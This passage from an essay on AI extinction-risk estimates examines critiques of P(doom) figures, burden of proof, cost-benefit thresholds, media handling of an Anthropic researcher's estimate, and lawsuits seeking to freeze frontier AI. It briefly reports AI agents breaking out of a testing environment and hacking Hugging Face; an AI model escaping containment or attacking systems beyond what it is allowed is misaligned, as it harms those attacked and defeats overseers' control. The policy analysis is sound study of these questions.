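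The third step is a little too strong. Forecasters could build a record on rare events with far fewer questions than Narayanan and Kapoor calculate, though it would still be doubtful that the skill carries over to AI. A bigger problem is that someone can argue for restrictions without giving any probability, by pointing to things the public can examine. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident is weak evidence about extinction, but it is evidence about whether companies can control their systems, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of P(doom).

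### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Someone who believes this can reasonably think AI might also do enormous harm. In AI safety circles, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so it may attract people who already worry about extinction. A few elections would expose forecasters who systematically favoured incumbents, but people who estimate extinction risk get little evidence that could correct their biases.

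The AI safety leaders' mean was about twice the AI researchers', which fits this account fairly well. The superforecasters' median fits it badly. It was 0.38 percent, the lowest of any group in the tournament, but it should be high if forecasting attracts worried people. Either the attraction is weak or an unbiased group would have gone lower still. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, but think even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates.

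Other pressures push estimates of the risk down. AI researchers earn their living from the technology, and someone convinced that it will kill everyone may never have joined the field. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out because of their view of where the burden of proof lies.

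### The burden of proof

One reply is that people who reject numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader could take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. They come close to giving a figure when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described her views as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies an optimist's P(doom) of roughly 0.015 percent.

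They tell the story to show that the same number means different things to different people. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer a blunt statement in words, like the one that hundreds of researchers and company heads signed in 2023. But Khan's remark also supports using numbers, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind.

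Numbers also make it easier to see when people change their minds. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. In the same period, newspapers published confident articles arguing that it wouldn't happen. Anyone can now compare both with what happened. Nobody could do that after extinction, so the benefit is mostly limited to forecasts of events that would come before it.

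Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A more damaging objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that it is hard to see how they know what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader accepts their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asks why governments shouldn't also check that the policies help if the risk is high.

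They answer in a footnote to the essay that the "burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". Advocates use high estimates to justify limits on freedom, so they must defend those estimates, including against the charge of upward bias. If people used low estimates to justify restrictive policies, those estimates would need the same scrutiny.

This rule is reasonable if restrictions are the imposition that needs justifying. Supporters of restrictions think AI development is what needs justifying, because AI companies are exposing everyone to a danger that few people agreed to. The nonprofits that sued AI developers in November 2026 argue that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. On that view, the companies have to show that their systems are safe, and the lack of a reliable estimate counts against them. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it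 is about what a government should do by default when nobody knows the risk.

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that people can label some dangers "speculative risk" and then give them lower priority, and that controlling AI systems would be enough without aligning them.

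### When a measure is worth its cost

The burden of proof matters less if a policy makes sense at every plausible estimate. A simple cost-benefit rule shows when that is so. A measure is worth its cost if

risk > cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

The table values the loss of 8 billion lives at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion in total, and assumes the measure removes a tenth of the risk. It shows how high the risk has to be to justify the measure, and whether three of the survey figures exceed that level.

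| Cost of the measure | Risk needed | Superforecasters' median, 0.38% | Researchers' median, 5% | Researchers' mean, 16.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.00125% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $100 trillion | 12.5% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |

The long dispute between superforecasters and AI experts does not affect the decision on the $10 billion measure. Even someone who puts the risk at 0.015 percent, an optimist by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, should support it, though someone who puts it at one in 15 million, the college graduates' median in the "1 in X" format, should not. For the $100 trillion measure, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the decision depends on whether an official uses the median or the mean of the same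 1,321 answers from researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask why it should matter if policymakers believe the risk is 1 percent when it is really 0.01 percent. On these assumptions, a 1 percent risk justifies spending up to $8 trillion, and a 0.01 percent risk up to $80 billion. Either figure would justify a fairly large research programme, but only the higher one would justify measures that cost trillions.

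The other inputs are also guesses. If a life is valued at $10 million, the $100 trillion measure is worth its cost at a risk of 1.25 percent or more, and both the median and the mean are above that. The 16.2 percent also includes disempowerment. If extinction makes up less than about 77 percent of that figure, the risk of extinction alone is below the earlier threshold of 12.5 percent, and the measure is not worth its cost unless the loss from disempowerment is counted too.

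The share of the risk removed is probably the hardest input to estimate. If the $100 trillion measure removes half the risk, it is worth its cost once the risk reaches 2.5 percent. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk would have to be 125 percent, so no probability could justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would raise the risk, the share is negative, and a higher P(doom) is a stronger reason to reject the restrictions.

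Sarma and colleagues make a similar criticism of ordinary forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether any particular action would change it. They recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as how AI's progress would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. An expert might put the risk of extinction at 16 percent if development continues as now and 12 percent if governments license the largest training runs, which means licensing would lower the risk by four percentage points. The $100 trillion measure needs to lower the risk by 1.25 points to justify its cost, so it would be worth it on this expert's figures.

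Even the condition "if development continues as now" is unclear. Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. Astronomers avoid this problem by estimating the risk assuming no human response. AI has no obvious baseline without safety work, because it exists only through human effort and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two experts who both say 16 percent may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

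### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The rule becomes much less helpful when the loss is enormous. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If there would have been 10 quadrillion such lives, each valued at $1 million, the $100 trillion measure would pass at a risk of one in 10 million. Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the risk at one in five million, so even his estimate would justify spending a year of the world's output under this rule.

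Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. If the loss from extinction is infinite, any risk above zero justifies action, and preventing extinction becomes everyone's top priority at all times. The rule also can't be used to choose between policies, because a restriction on AI with even a one in a billion chance of causing extinction in some unexpected way would have an infinite expected loss too.

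This criticism doesn't apply to every argument from a small probability. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* proposes that a 1 percent chance that humanity will, within a decade, develop technology it might not survive is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. One percent is not tiny by the standards of ordinary insurance, and a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected 80 million deaths, not counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 percent risk would have drastic implications, including much higher spending on safety and perhaps a halt to AI development, but they object that nobody has shown the risk to be 1 percent.

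Officials can test whether an argument relies on the exact probability or on the value of future generations by dividing the probability by ten and counting only people alive today. The $10 billion measure passes easily with the superforecasters' figure, but the $100 trillion measure fails even with the researchers' mean. Justifying the larger measure therefore requires either much more confidence in the probability or placing a large value on future generations.

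### How governments and companies used the numbers

Officials and companies rarely calculate anything like this in public. The number that reached most people in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was "\>10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That figure is a lower limit, so it is consistent with believing the chance is 11 percent or 90 percent.

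The figure changed as it spread. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the deadline as "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. By November, CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* described "a 10% chance", omitting both the deadline and the words "more than". The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, noting that Hubinger gave a personal view and that Anthropic had not assigned a probability to extinction.

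Anthropic's own risk assessment in August expressed risk in words rather than numbers. The International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that does automated research "low", but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. This is compatible with Hubinger's figure, because he was worried about future superintelligence and also called the risk from current models low. But "low" is as hard to interpret as "negligible". Athrappully reports that Anthropic also warned, in a November filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning concerns the size of the loss rather than its probability.

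Several political measures appeared at about the same time as Hubinger's post. The L.A. Times describes Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and new California laws on independent verification and a registry of AI auditors. Sanders had already written to the companies in August, so Hubinger's number can't have prompted his campaign. If the California laws reduce the risk at all and cost as little as such rules usually do, they would be easy to justify at any of the survey estimates. A ban could cost far more, and the case for it depends much more on the number. When CBS News asked about Coxon's claims, the British government promised to ground its policy decisions "in the evidence" but didn't give a probability.

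Advocates tend to present a probability alongside policy proposals. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told a conference in India that there was roughly a one in three chance of extinction or of a catastrophic derailment of civilisation. He said the figure was intuitive and did not come from a formal model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). He also called for independent auditors, mandatory reports of loss-of-control incidents, and licences for major training runs. Someone who thought his estimate was a hundred times too high could still support the auditors and the reports.

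### Probabilities in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), paragraph 8 of the complaint cites Amodei's 2025 estimate of about a 25 percent risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* adds that he put the chance of it going well at three in four.

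The plaintiffs write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to devastating outcomes, which may include the death of everyone on earth. Amodei's 25 percent covers more than extinction, and his phrase doesn't show how much of it is for extinction. The complaint also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this is a probability above 50 percent, but he may well have been joking.

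The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Amodei's number is most useful to them as an admission, because it is evidence of what the head of a company believed about his own industry's product, whether or not 25 percent is a good estimate. It is much weaker evidence that the danger is that large, which may be why the plaintiffs also describe incidents such as the Hugging Face hack. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response.

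Survey figures have also reached the courts. In 2023, anonymous plaintiffs who accused OpenAI of misusing personal data compared AI to a plane that "over half of the surveyed AI experts" gave at least a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board, a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In the 2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. A smaller group answered a question about losing control, and their median was 10 percent, so at least half of them gave 10 percent or more. But that question counted disempowerment as well as extinction, while the plane comparison covers only death.

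Other plaintiffs have asked for remedies that don't require an agreed probability. The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, and that Florida wants outside oversight of OpenAI's new models. A judge could apply such a condition without choosing between estimates of 0.38 and 25 percent, although deciding what counts as "aligned" might be just as hard.

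Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AI the way military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. Governments could prepare for several AI scenarios and agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider. One trigger they suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. This avoids much of the false precision, but planners can't prepare for everything. To put AI on the list and leave out an alien invasion, they still need a rough idea of which is more probable.

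### What a usable report would state

A single percentage could be more useful to policymakers if it came with a few other facts. The table lists those facts for the researchers' survey and for Hubinger's post.

| What to state | AI researchers, 2023 | Hubinger, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI kills all humans |
| Time span | No limit | The next decade |
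| Conditions | None | None given |
| Respondents | 1,321 researchers, from a survey that about 15% of those invited took part in | One person, who works on alignment at Anthropic |
| Distribution | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% from 0 to 70% | "More than 10%", with no upper limit |
| Reasons | The survey did not ask | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
| Strength of the evidence for and against | The survey did not ask | Not given |

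The choice of event needs particular care, because extinction means that everyone dies. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. A policymaker who sees only an extinction estimate would miss that danger. A catastrophe that kills one billion people and is eight times as likely as extinction has the same expected number of deaths among people alive today, and governments might find it easier to prevent.

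The article also recommends examining the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind each estimate, which would show whether respondents know the subjects their estimates depend on. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that most of the worried people inside AI companies know very little about the fields where they expect the catastrophe to start. An AI researcher who fears an engineered pandemic may be a good judge of what AI will be able to do but a poor judge of how a disease would spread. If her reasons appear next to her number, a biologist can check her assumptions about the disease.

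Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to come with an explanation of the method and the evidence. They consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a good example because it published its participants' reasons at length. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect numbers from researchers and report the totals. That seems too harsh when a survey publishes its wording and the spread of its answers, since readers can at least learn that researchers disagree widely and that many don't consider the risk negligible.

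For the last row of the table, Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that this catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Survey organisers could add both questions with little extra effort, and the answers would distinguish an expert who has good grounds for thinking the risk is low from one who has no idea and writes a low number.

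Lohn warns that policymakers should be as sceptical of these answers as of probabilities. Plausibility depends only on the evidence against a catastrophe, so he also expects that experts' ignorance could produce alarmingly high figures for it, which could motivate more aggressive policy. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the same ignorance. An official who reads that the evidence is weak on both sides would still have to decide whether the companies or their critics carry the burden of proof.
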